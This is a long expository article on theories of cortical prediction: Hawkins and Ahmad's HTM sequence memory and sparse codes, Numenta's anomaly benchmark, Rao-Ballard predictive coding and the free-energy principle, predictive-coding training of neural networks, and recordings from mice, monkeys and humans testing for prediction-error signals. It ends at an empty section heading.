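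A cell in the predictive state fires slightly earlier than its neighbours when the feedforward input arrives. It then excites inhibitory cells, which silence the neighbours before they can fire. A correctly predicted input therefore activates fewer cells than an unexpected one. If a neuron has 6,000 synapses and uses about 20 to recognise each pattern, it can learn to enter the predictive state in roughly 300 situations.

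### Why the same C leads to D or to Y

Hawkins and Ahmad use two sequences, ABCD and XBCY, to show what a network of such neurons can do. Each letter stands for a pattern of input. The network should predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. Because B and C come just before the prediction in both sequences, a network that responded only to the last one or two letters couldn't distinguish the two cases.

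The model groups its cells into minicolumns, the thin vertical bands that Mountcastle proposed. All the cells in a minicolumn respond to the same feedforward input, but each learns to recognise a different context. The letter C always activates the same minicolumns. Before learning, every cell in them fires. After learning, one cell in each minicolumn fires when C follows A and B, and another fires when C follows X and B. Hawkins and Ahmad label these two sets of cells C′ and C″.

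Suppose the trained network receives A. Nothing predicted it, so all the cells in A's minicolumns fire. Their signals put the B′ cells into the predictive state. When B arrives, the B′ cells fire first, silence the other cells in their minicolumns, and prepare the C′ cells. When C arrives, the C′ cells fire and prepare the cells for D. If the sequence starts with X instead, B and C activate the B″ and C″ cells, and the network predicts Y.

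| Input | Cells that fire for C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C′ | D |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y |
| B, C, with nothing before | C′ and C″ | D and Y |

In the last row, B arrives without context, so all the cells in its minicolumns fire, including B′ and B″. Both versions of C then enter the predictive state, and the network goes on to predict both endings.

Learning requires only information available at each dendrite. The model gives every possible synapse a number between 0 and 1, called its permanence, and the synapse has an effect only when this number passes a threshold. When a cell correctly anticipates its input, the model strengthens the synapses that helped and weakens the inactive ones on the same stretch of dendrite. When an input is unexpected, the model picks the cell in each minicolumn whose dendrites came closest to recognising the context, and trains that cell to recognise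 it next time. When a prediction doesn't come true, the model very slightly weakens the synapses that led to it.

Hawkins and Ahmad say their model would work with any small group of cells that share a feedforward response and can inhibit one another. It therefore doesn't depend on Mountcastle's minicolumns having the clear edges that anatomists have failed to find. The cells need to excite one another while they learn their shared response, but inhibit one another when one of them has predicted the input. Hawkins and Ahmad expect the brain to have a way of switching between the two, but don't propose one.

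### The mathematics of sparse codes

These predictions depend on a dendrite recognising a pattern across thousands of cells from only a few synapses. Hawkins and Ahmad argue that it can do so because the cortex uses sparse distributed representations, codes in which only a small fraction of a large number of cells is active and each active cell carries part of the meaning.

Let n be the number of cells that a stretch of dendrite, or segment, could connect to, and a the number active at any moment. The segment has s synapses, all of them on cells that belong to the pattern it has learned, and it produces a pulse when at least t of them are active. If some unrelated pattern appears at random, the chance that it sets off the segment by mistake is:

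P(false match) = Σ [C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b)] / C(n, a), summed from b = t to b = s

C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The first term on top counts the ways exactly b of the segment's synapses could be active. The second counts the ways to place the remaining active cells among those the segment doesn't connect to. The bottom term counts all possible patterns.

If 40 of 2,000 cells are active, and a segment has 20 synapses and a threshold of 10, an unrelated pattern would activate an average of only 0.4 synapses. The formula gives it about a 5 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the threshold. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, give an almost identical case with 2,048 cells and find a chance below one in a trillion.

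Such small probabilities matter because a network has so many segments. Hawkins and Ahmad simulated a network of 65,536 neurons with 128 segments each, or about 8.4 million segments in all. If each segment had a 5 in 10 trillion chance of a false match, this network would produce one false match in roughly 240,000 inputs. If 200 of the 2,000 cells were active instead of 40, the chance for each segment would rise to about 6 in a million, and the network would produce around 50 false matches at every input. If half the cells were active, an unrelated pattern would set off a given segment more often than not.

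Because a segment with 20 synapses has a threshold of only 10, it can also recognise its pattern when half of the cells it connects to fail to fire. In their paper on neurons, Ahmad and Hawkins consider a pattern of 300 active cells in a population of 10,000, and a segment with 30 synapses and a threshold of 12. Even if a fifth of the active cells fail to fire, the chance that the segment misses the pattern is less than one in ten million.

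Sparse codes also let the network hold several predictions at once, as it does with D and Y. The cells for both enter the predictive state together, and when the next input comes, the network checks whether its cells fall within the combined set. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate the chance that all the cells of an unrelated pattern would fall within that set. For 1,024 cells with 20 active in each pattern, the chance is about 1 in 5.5 billion after the network has combined 20 patterns. With 40 patterns it is still less than 1 in 100,000, but it rises quickly after that.

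These calculations assume that the patterns are random. In a useful code they wouldn't be, because similar things would share cells. Hawkins and Ahmad rely on this for generalisation. They say that even a 20% overlap between two patterns implies a shared meaning, so the network can recognise new but related patterns and "make novel predictions based on analogy". The formula explains why unrelated patterns are rarely confused, but not how a brain comes to represent related things with overlapping patterns.

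Another drawback of the new model is that it drops the earlier model's probabilities. A cell is either in the predictive state or not, so after B and C alone, the network predicts D and Y equally, even if D has followed a hundred times as often. More context can narrow the choice, but the network has no built-in way to rank the endings that remain.

### What the simulation tested

Hawkins and Ahmad gave their network a stream of random elements mixed with repeated sequences six elements long. They designed the stream so that a perfect predictor would be right only half the time. The network reached this limit after about 2,500 elements. A version with one cell per minicolumn, which can't represent context, reached only about 33%. When they changed the sequences at element 3,000, accuracy dropped and then recovered as the network learned the new ones. Disabling up to 40% of the cells had almost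 no effect on accuracy.

The results show that the predictive neuron works as a memory for sequences, but the simulation tested little of the 2004 hierarchy, because it covered a single layer of cells and left out the apical synapses that would carry feedback. Hawkins and Ahmad describe the network as a memory of transitions, with no representation of where a sequence begins or ends, so it has no stable name for a sequence to send to a region above. In the book, Hawkins listed the time since the last note among the things a listener needs to predict the next one. This network doesn't represent timing, so it couldn't tell a melody from the same notes in a different rhythm.

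Another group has since built a more biologically realistic version of the model. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* notes that HTM runs in abstract time steps and that its learning rules correspond only partly to known biology. The paper rebuilds the sequence memory from model neurons that run in continuous time and have physically meaningful parameters. The rebuilt network still learns sequences like ABCD and XBCY, which is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on Numenta's simplifications.

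### HTM as a product

Numenta's most visible use of HTM was to detect anomalies, or unusual behaviour, in streams of data such as a machine's temperature or a server's load. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, explain why HTM suits this task. The detector has to flag an anomaly immediately, without seeing later data, and it has to keep learning, because a software update may permanently change what counts as normal.

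The basic score follows from the model neuron. At each step, the program finds what share of the active cells the network had predicted and subtracts it from one. A perfectly predicted input scores 0 and a completely unexpected one scores 1. If the network had predicted two different inputs, either one scores 0.

This score would raise too many false alarms on noisy data. The time a website takes to respond, for example, often jumps for no important reason. Ahmad and Purdy therefore add a second step, which compares the average of the last 10 scores with the spread of the last 8,000. An isolated jump in a noisy stream has little effect, but a run of jumps raises the alarm, as does a stream that suddenly becomes easier to predict. Ahmad and Purdy point out that this step would work with any method that produces an anomaly score, so some of the detector's success may have little to do with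 HTM.

Numenta also created the best-known test of its own product. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a collection of data streams with a scoring system, and compared four detectors on it. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. In 2016 Ahmad and Purdy reported that Numenta's detector had the best results of any method they tested.

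Other detectors later overtook Numenta's HTM. A copy of the benchmark's scoreboard on ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists ARTime at 74.9, HTM at between 69.7 and 70.5, and CAD OSE at 69.9. When the scoring penalises false alarms more heavily, CAD OSE leads with 67.0, followed by ARTime with 65.1 and HTM with about 62.

Deep learning has done better still by a different measure. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares methods on the benchmark's data by their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, scored 0.688, while two versions of HTM scored 0.520 and 0.560. Numenta's researchers had earlier reported a closer result on the related task of predicting real-world sequences.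 In an abstract for the *26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Ahmad, Cui and Hawkins (2017) wrote that their network was about as accurate as an LSTM, while learning continuously and coping better with damage.

The benchmark is a weak test of Hawkins's theory of the brain. A detector only needs to register that something unexpected has happened, whereas a listener who hears a wrong note also works out what the new note belongs to. The results matter more for his claim that understanding the cortex is the way to build better machines. HTM gave Numenta a competitive product for a while, but methods not based on the cortex later outperformed it.

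By the time ARTime took the lead, Numenta was focused on other work. The forum post *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark* thanks Numenta's staff for adding the result promptly despite this. Hawkins had turned to a problem he raised in 2004, that most of what people sense depends on how they move. A network that learns only the order of its inputs can't predict what a finger will feel next on a cup without information about where the finger is going. His next theory therefore gave every column a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. Numenta turned to deep learning, which had overtaken HTM.

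## Predictive coding: predictions down, errors up

The idea that perception involves prediction is older than Hawkins's work. In the 1860s the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing is unconscious inference, in which the brain works out what probably caused the light reaching the eye. In 1999, five years before *On Intelligence*, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned a version of this idea into a working model of the visual cortex. In their scheme, called predictive coding, each region predicts the activity of the region below it, and the lower region sends back only the error in that prediction. Predictive coding is the best-known mathematical theory of hierarchical prediction, and it developed separately from Hawkins's theory.

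### Estimates, errors and learning

Rao and Ballard treat a small patch of an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, I. In the first level of their model, the neurons' firing rates, r, together form an estimate of what caused the image. Each neuron stands for a feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, and the synaptic strengths, U, record what each feature looks like in pixels. Multiplying U by r gives the predicted image, Ur. The second level has its own neurons and synapses, and it predicts the first-level firing rates in the same way. This top-down prediction is r_td.

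A good estimate r has to explain the image and also fit the prediction from above. Rao and Ballard measure how badly it does so with a cost:

E = (1/σ²) |I − Ur|² + (1/σ_td²) |r − r_td|²

The vertical bars with a small 2 mean "square each difference and add them up". The two variances, σ² and σ_td², measure how noisy the input and the prediction from above are. The full model adds penalties on r and U, based on which values are likely before any image arrives. If the noise follows a bell curve, the r that makes the whole sum smallest is the most probable explanation of the image.

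The network finds this r by repeatedly changing its firing rates in the direction that lowers the cost. Leaving out the penalties, the rule is:

change in r = k₁ [ (1/σ²) Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (1/σ_td²)(r_td − r) ]

The first term is the error from below. Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped, and it delivers each pixel's error to the neurons whose features include that pixel. The second term pulls r towards the prediction from above, and k₁ sets the step size.

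Learning works on the same cost but more slowly. Once r has settled, the synapses change so that the same firing rates would predict the image a little better:

change in U = (k₂/σ²) (I − Ur) rᵀ

Each synapse changes by the error on one side multiplied by the firing rate on the other. This change requires no information from elsewhere in the network, which is a large part of why the theory appeals to neuroscientists.

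### An input of 4 and a prediction of 2

In a simple case with one neuron, one pixel and U equal to 1, the neuron predicts a brightness equal to its firing rate, r. The pixel's value is 4, and the level above predicts a firing rate of 2. If both variances are 1, the cost is (4 − r)² + (2 − r)². If r starts at 2 and k₁ is 0.25, the error from below is 2 and the error from above is 0, so r rises by 0.5 to 2.5. The next steps take it to 2.75 and 2.875, and it settles at 3, where the two errors are 1 and −1 and cancel.

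If the prediction's variance is four times the input's, the weighted squared error becomes (4 − r)² + (2 − r)²/4, and the estimate settles at 3.6, much closer to the input.

The precision of a signal is one divided by its variance. The settled estimate is the average of the two signals, weighted by their precision: (1 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 3.6. A brain that worked this way would give visual signals more weight at noon than at dusk. Some researchers have proposed that attention is simply an increase in the precision of certain errors. Critics reply that this explains how people deliberately attend to a place, but not other forms of attention.

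In the version with equal variances, an error of 1 remains between the input and the prediction Ur, so the synapse changes too. If k₂ is 0.01, U grows by 0.01 × 1 × 3, from 1 to 1.03. The same firing rate of 3 would then predict a brightness of 3.09.

### Why some cells respond less to a longer line

Physiologists had known since the 1960s about end-stopped cells in the visual cortex. Such a cell responds strongly to a short line in its receptive field, the part of the scene that drives it, but weakly or not at all if the line extends beyond the field. This is odd for a line detector, since the part of the line inside the field has not changed.

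Rao and Ballard trained a small network on thousands of patches from five photographs of natural scenes. Three first-level modules received overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, one patch each, and a second-level module received the output of all three. The first level learned features that looked like edges and bars, and the second level learned combinations of them. After training, the cells that carried errors upward responded strongly to a short dark bar, but most of them barely responded to a longer one.

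This happened because the network was trained on photographs of nature, where short isolated bars are rare. A line in one small area usually continues into the next. With a long bar, the second level received evidence of the line from all three patches and predicted its middle accurately, so little error remained. With a short bar, its prediction was wrong. Of the 32 error cells in the central module, 28 lost more than half of their peak response when the bar was long. When Rao and Ballard disconnected the feedback, only five cells still lost that much.

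The resemblance is more impressive because they had not fitted the model to recordings from neurons. But they pointed out that their equations can be rearranged so that inhibition between neighbouring cells in one region replaces some of the feedback. The simulation therefore explains why a cortex that signals errors would contain end-stopped cells, but it doesn't show whether feedback from a higher region causes end-stopping in animals.

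### A wiring diagram for predictions and errors

Rao and Ballard suggested that the error cells were in layers 2 and 3, where feedforward axons start. In 2012 Andre Bastos and colleagues, including Karl Friston, proposed where the other parts of the scheme were located. In their proposal, pyramidal cells in the upper layers calculate errors and send them to the next region up, while those in the deep layers, 5 and 6, hold the estimates and send predictions down.

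The axons that run between regions excite their targets, but predictions are supposed to cancel activity. Bastos and colleagues therefore needed feedback to act through local inhibitory cells, such as those in layer 1. They also expected predictions to travel at lower frequencies than errors, because an estimate builds up from many errors over time, which smooths out fast changes. Physiologists can look for this difference in living brains.

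Negative errors are harder to fit into the diagram. An input can be weaker than predicted, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. The cortex might have one population of cells for "more than predicted" and another for "less than predicted", as Rao and Ballard suggested. Other theorists propose that each neuron compares prediction and input in its own dendrites, without separate error cells, which resembles the model neuron of Hawkins and Ahmad. Neuroscientists have not settled on any of these versions.

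### The free-energy principle

Friston made predictive coding a special case of something much broader. He proposed that the brain minimises a quantity called free energy:

F = D[q, p(causes | input)] − log p(input)

Here q stands for the brain's current beliefs about what is causing its input. D measures how far these beliefs are from those given by probability theory, and is never negative. The last term, including its minus sign, is the surprise, which is large when the input is improbable. F can therefore never be smaller than the surprise, and a brain can reduce F without calculating the surprise directly. If the noise follows a bell curve and the brain keeps a single best estimate, F reduces to half the function that Rao and Ballard minimise, plus terms that depend on the variances. By minimising F, the brain then also finds what precision to give each signal.

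An animal can lower its free energy by acting as well as by revising its estimate. In the example above, the estimate moved towards the input, but the animal could instead have turned its head so that the input fell from 4 towards 2. Friston thinks that in ordinary movement the motor cortex sends down predictions of the sensations that should come from the limbs, and reflexes make those predictions come true. He calls this active inference. He also claims that anything that holds itself together in a changing environment, even a single cell, behaves as if it were minimising free energy.

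Critics object that a principle this general can't be tested. If animals minimise surprise, they ask, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Friston answers that an animal expects to eat and explore, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. But this answer lets a theorist fit almost any behaviour to the principle by giving the animal suitable expectations.

Friston accepts that nobody could falsify the free-energy principle itself. He compares it to the principle of least action, a mathematical rule from which physicists derive particular theories, and says that experimenters should test the theories derived from his principle, such as predictive coding with error cells in the upper layers. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that finding those cells would support predictive coding and add very little support for the free-energy principle, since failing to find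 them wouldn't have refuted it.

### How this differs from Hawkins's theory

Predictive coding needs cells, or at least parts of cells, that signal the difference between prediction and input. Hawkins and Ahmad's network has none. Its predictions only prime cells to fire, and more cells fire when the input is a surprise. Hawkins's 2004 book did include cells that fire only when the input is unexpected, but they pass the input itself up the hierarchy, whereas Rao and Ballard's cells pass up what is left after the prediction is subtracted from the input. Both accounts predict more activity after a surprise, so finding that increase alone doesn't show which is right.

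"Predict" also means different things in the two theories. Rao and Ballard's prediction, Ur, is a reconstruction of the current image from static causes such as edges and textures. They described an extension in which another set of synapses would turn the present estimate into a forecast of the next one, but they did not use it in their simulations, which needed only still pictures. Hawkins's sequence memory only forecasts what comes next, so it cannot predict a single picture with nothing before it.

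Predictive coding uses graded quantities and probabilities, while Hawkins and Ahmad's network uses sparse sets of cells that are either primed or not. Predictive coding can therefore give one signal four times the weight of another and settle on an intermediate value such as 3.6, which the sparse network can't do. However, the sparse network can keep several possible next inputs separate until one arrives. Rao and Ballard's network settles on a single estimate, and a compromise between two possibilities may match neither. Rao and Ballard also used a penalty that favours sparse activity in some of their simulations, so sparseness alone doesn't distinguish the theories.

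### Predictive coding as a way to train networks

Engineers train nearly all large neural networks by backpropagation. The training program starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Few neuroscientists think the brain does exactly this, because each synapse would need information from all the layers after it. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding, in which each synapse uses only information from the neurons it connects, can come close to the same result.

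Whittington and Bogacz had to reverse the direction of the predictions in Rao and Ballard's model, where each level predicts the level nearer the senses. In their networks, predictions run from input to output, as signals do in an ordinary neural network (Seely and Gould, 2026, *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*). The errors spread back towards the input.

*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) describes training in two phases. The program fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer. In the first phase, the neurons in between adjust their activity until the sum of the squared errors is as low as possible. The weights change only in the second phase.

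A chain of three neurons shows how the result differs from backpropagation. Let the input be 1, both weights 1 and the correct answer 3. An ordinary network would output 1, an error of 2, and backpropagation would raise both weights by the same amount. In the predictive-coding version, the middle neuron settles at 2, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 3 needed for the correct answer. This leaves an error of 1 on each side. Each weight changes by its error times the activity feeding into it, so the second weight rises twice as much (1 × 2) as the first (1 × 1).

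Innocenti and his co-authors proved that, with suitable scaling, the weight changes in predictive coding and backpropagation become the same in linear networks that are much wider than they are deep. They also found close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. The brain is much wider than it is deep, so they suggest it could get the benefits of backpropagation from local signals alone.

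### How far the networks have scaled

Depth has been the main obstacle. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) reports that performance falls once a network has more than about seven layers, because the errors stay concentrated near the output and the early layers learn almost nothing. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) rescaled the signals between layers, which made it possible for the first time to train networks of more than 100 layers stably, though only on simple image tasks. Seely and Gould gave each layer a running total of its past errors, which spreads the learning signal more evenly. Their networks matched backpropagation with up to 128 layers on small pictures of digits and clothes. On the harder CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they improved on standard predictive coding but still fell short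 of backpropagation.

In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) changed the wiring instead. If units can signal only their neighbours, an error needs 255 steps to cross a chain of 256 units. They folded such a chain onto a 16-by-16 grid and linked some units that had become neighbours, so that no unit was more than 18 steps from the output. The network recognised 97.6% of handwritten digits, about the same as a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. But it ran for only 32 steps at a time, too few for any signal to follow the whole chain, so it learned a much shallower function than the chain's length suggests.

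The largest image task so far is full-size ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer network on it. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test pictures, against 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, had an error rate of 15.3%. Kerjan and his co-authors believe theirs is the first predictive-coding network trained at this scale, although *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) mentions earlier recurrent versions with weaker ImageNet results.

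They trained the network with equilibrium propagation instead of the standard rule, which fixes the output to the correct answer. Equilibrium propagation nudges the output slightly towards the answer, lets the network settle, and then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference between the two settled states determines how each weight changes. As the nudge gets smaller, these changes approach those of backpropagation. On a smaller version of ImageNet, this worked considerably better than fixing the output.

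Salvatori and Forasassi joined a few layers into a loop instead of building a deep stack. They let the activity go round until it settled, so a harder problem could take more time without needing a deeper network. One such network solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in a single attempt, and 99.3% when it tried 1,024 versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and kept its highest-confidence answer. They also trained a looped transformer with 8.7 million parameters on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, the largest language datasets anyone had tried with predictive coding. It predicted text about as well as the same network trained by a conventional method. Each training set had 48 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while large language models are trained on trillions.

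These results show that local learning can do much more than it could a few years ago. They give less support to Hawkins's hope that copying the cortex will produce better machines, because much of the progress has come from bringing predictive coding closer to backpropagation. Predictive coding is also slow. In a thesis, Innocenti asks whether the method has any practical advantage on the graphics processors that AI companies use, and gives the short answer "no". The neurons have to settle before every weight change, which multiplies the computation required by roughly a hundred in networks of more than 100 layers.

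Special hardware might change this, since a circuit could settle physically instead of simulating each step. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) explores this possibility, and Salvatori and Forasassi think a small analogue loop could run longer on harder inputs without getting bigger. Kerjan and his co-authors, who ran everything on graphics processors, say it is still unclear whether anyone could build predictive-coding networks efficiently in hardware.

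## What brain recordings show about cortical prediction

Engineers can train networks by predictive coding whether or not the cortex works that way. To find out what the cortex does, neuroscientists lead an animal or a person to expect something, break the expectation and record the response. Neurons usually respond more to the unexpected input. Many researchers have treated this as evidence of prediction error, although cells that predict nothing can produce the same result.

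### Adaptation, surprise and anticipation

Most sensory neurons respond less and less to a repeated input, an effect called adaptation. Suppose a mouse hears tone A many times and then hears tone B. The cells tuned to A have adapted, while those tuned to B have not, so B produces the larger response even if the mouse's brain has formed no expectation.

A response to surprise depends on what the animal has learned. The same tone, following the same recent tones, should produce a larger response if the animal expected something else. That larger response would still be only a consequence of the prediction. To observe the prediction itself, researchers have to find activity before the input arrives that reflects what the animal expects.

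The local-global design separates surprise from adaptation. Experimenters repeat the sequence AAAB until the animal expects the change at the end, then occasionally present AAAA.

| Sequence | Does the last item differ from the one before? | Is the last item unexpected? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAB | Yes | No | Local oddball |
| AAAA | No | Yes | Global oddball |

Adaptation should produce a strong response to the final B and a weak one to the final A. Predictive coding implies the reverse, because a brain that has learned the sequence can cancel its response to the B but not to the extra A.

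### Rare sounds and missing sounds

In people, the best-known response to a rare sound is the mismatch negativity, a change in voltage at the scalp when a different sound interrupts a repeated one. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, object that this test doesn't separate surprise from adaptation. They add that responses to local oddballs persist under deep anaesthesia, when the frontal cortex is inactive, so these responses can't depend on its predictions. Suppressing predictable input may not require a cortex. *Auditory Mismatch Negativity Under Predictive Coding Framework* cites studies that found such suppression in the output cells of the retina, which receives almost no feedback from the brain.

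Missing sounds are a better test, because silence doesn't excite fresh cells. *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex* describes high-speed imaging in female mice that heard regular sounds. When an expected sound was omitted, activity rose at the moment the sound was due. This response appeared in the temporal association area, a higher auditory region, and differed in size and shape from the ordinary response to a sound ending. *Hierarchical Deviant Processing in Auditory Cortex of Awake Mice* reports a similar gradient in eight mice that heard pairs of syllables. Swapping the syllables produced a mismatch response that was larger in the secondary auditory region than in A1.

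In *Parallel mechanisms signal a hierarchy of sequence structure violations*, another group used the local-global design in mouse auditory cortex, recording from single cells. According to the eLife assessment, there is compelling evidence that the responses to both kinds of oddball were prediction errors and not simply adaptation. However, responses due purely to the global violation were weak. One reviewer also notes that surprise responses appeared under anaesthesia, so at least some of them don't require an alert animal.

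### Mice on a treadmill

Georg Keller's laboratory studies expectations that come from an animal's own movement. In a 2012 experiment that *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes, a mouse with its head held still ran on a ball while stripes moved past on a screen. The faster the mouse ran, the faster the stripes moved. At random moments the experimenters stopped the stripes for one second. Some cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1 responded strongly to the stop, and more strongly if the mouse was running fast.

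In later experiments, the stripes moved independently of the mouse. According to *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, the activity of these cells matched the difference between the speed predicted from the mouse's running and the speed on the screen when the predicted speed was higher. This is the negative error that predictive coding requires. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* describes recordings by Jordan and Keller from inside single cells. When the stripes stopped, the voltage of most pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 moved towards the firing threshold, while the voltage of almost all the excitatory cells in layer 5 moved away from it.

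Running also makes V1 more active in general, which suggests a simpler explanation. In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) showed mice stripes that moved independently of their running, then stopped the stripes unexpectedly. V1 cells still responded strongly to the stop, and more strongly when the mouse ran. The responsive cells were also more likely to respond best to slow-moving stripes. A cell tuned to slow stripes, with its response amplified by running, would look much like an error cell even if it didn't compare visual input with a prediction.

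Keller's group replied that amplification by running could not explain the responses in layers 2 and 3. Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, answered that the new data reinforced many of their own findings. They objected that researchers had identified mismatch cells by comparing a running mouse that controlled the stripes with a stationary mouse watching a replay. This changes both whether the mouse runs and whether it controls the stripes. In a fairer comparison, the mouse runs both times and only its control of the stripes changes.

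General arousal is a less convincing explanation, because the V1 cells weren't signalling a brain-wide alarm. In *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, Keller's group stopped the stripes while recording from the auditory cortex and found no measurable response across the population of neurons. The mice didn't noticeably change speed, and their pupils, which widen with arousal, didn't change either.

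### What human imaging can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain. In 2012 Peter Kok, Janneke Jehee and Floris de Lange used it to scan volunteers as they viewed striped patterns. A tone before each pattern usually indicated its angle. V1 responded less when the pattern had the expected angle. Yet the researchers could work out the angle more accurately from the activity in V1, as if expectation had quietened mainly the cells poorly tuned to that angle.

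This fits predictive coding if error cells stop firing while other cells keep an accurate estimate. It also fits Hawkins and Ahmad's network, where a correctly predicted input activates fewer but more specific cells. fMRI can't easily distinguish these explanations. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* points out that each voxel, the smallest volume the scanner measures, contains an uncertain mixture of error cells and expectation cells.

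Imaging studies with the local-global design have also found responses to global oddballs in early sensory regions. So have studies of the electrical and magnetic fields outside the head, and of local field potentials, the combined electrical activity around an electrode inside the brain. Recordings of spikes, the pulses that neurons send to each other, mostly have not. Gabhart and her co-authors think the other methods largely pick up the input reaching a region, including feedback from higher regions, whereas spikes are its output. The fMRI signal follows some of the local field potentials closely but spike rates only weakly. A visual region could therefore appear active in a scan because the frontal cortex had sent it a signal, even if its own cells sent no errors onward.

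### Sixteen mice and two monkeys

Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, looked for such errors in the spikes themselves. They inserted six Neuropixels probes, thin shafts that each record from hundreds of points, into the visual cortex of each of 16 mice. For half the mice, the usual sequence was three striped patterns tilted to the right and then one tilted to the left. For the other half, the tilts were swapped. Each mouse watched its sequence 2,000 times over five sessions before the recordings. On the recording day, one sequence in five showed the first pattern a fourth time instead of changing the tilt.

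For comparison, the mice later saw sequences of four identical patterns over and over, so that the last one was now expected. Any extra response to that pattern when it had been a global oddball would then come from surprise. The animals' pupils reacted to both kinds of oddball, which suggests that the mice noticed them.

More than half the neurons responded to the local oddball, although the mice had seen it thousands of times. The response began in V1, reached higher regions later, and was strong in layers 2 and 3. Only about 6% of neurons responded to the global oddball. V1 as a whole showed no extra response to it, but three higher visual regions did. The highest of the three responded first, after 336 milliseconds, the next after 384, and the lowest after 394. Errors that travel up the hierarchy should reach the lowest region first and the highest last.

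Two macaques showed a similar pattern. V1 and V2 showed no population response to the global oddball, while the frontal cortex responded most strongly. The frontal eye field, which helps direct the eyes, responded after 32 milliseconds. A signal from the eye takes about that long to reach V1, so some of this activity may have been anticipation rather than a reaction to the pattern.

Westerberg and his colleagues also tested how predictions might cancel input. In the wiring diagram that Bastos and others proposed in 2012, local inhibitory cells do the cancelling, so they should become less active when a prediction fails. The researchers identified two common types of these cells in mice by making them sensitive to light. Both types became more active during local oddballs, and neither responded as a group to global ones. Bastos, now a leading critic of the wiring he helped propose, is the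 senior researcher on this study.

A September 2025 version of the study has a more cautious title, *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, but its main results are the same. Earlier spike recordings from monkeys agree with these results. In one study, V1 and V4, a mid-level visual region, responded no differently when an image came earlier or later in a sequence than the monkey expected. In another, researchers recorded from a mid-level auditory region and the frontal eye field. Global oddballs affected 9% of the frontal neurons, and the researchers could detect these oddballs from the pattern of frontal spikes only while the monkeys were awake. They could not detect them from the auditory region at all.

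### The defenders' reply

Global oddballs rule out adaptation as an explanation by presenting the one item to which the cells have already adapted. An error signal might therefore be present but too weak to overcome the adaptation. *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026) gives some support to this possibility. Fewer than ten repetitions of a sequence of four As followed by a B were enough to change the response in V1. V1 responded strongly when a new item, C, replaced B, or when B came unpredictably. It responded very weakly when a fifth A replaced B, although this ending was just as unexpected.

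The responses to C and to the unpredictable B required feedback from the anterior cingulate area, part of the frontal cortex. Adaptation in V1 wouldn't explain why they depend on this feedback. Gabhart and her co-authors describe a similar result in mice, where blocking input from the frontal cortex to V1 abolished the extra response to rare patterns. They doubt that such signals are strong enough to drive the next region, because the signals didn't produce a population response to global oddballs. The results still make it hard to argue that V1 receives no predictions, but they leave open whether it sends errors to higher regions.

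The animals in the large study also had no task beyond watching, and in many versions of predictive coding, unattended errors get little weight. Gabhart and her co-authors reply that attention usually changes firing in V1, V2 and V4 by only about 5 to 23%, too little to create a strong response where none was visible. But those percentages come from experiments with ordinary images, and attention could affect an error signal more. Giving the animals a task that depends on the oddball would test this.

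Other defenders question whether sequences of stripes are a good test. In *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex*, Heilbron and de Lange (2026) used a generative AI model to estimate how predictable each patch of a natural photograph was from its surroundings. They compared these estimates with recordings from mouse visual cortex. V1 neurons were most sensitive to simple features such as edges, but their responses depended most on how predictable the patch's more complex features were. They report that this effect was strongest in the upper layers, where predictive coding places the error cells. The timing of the responses showed no clear pattern and so gave no evidence that predictions arrived from higher regions.

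### OpenScope's shared experiment

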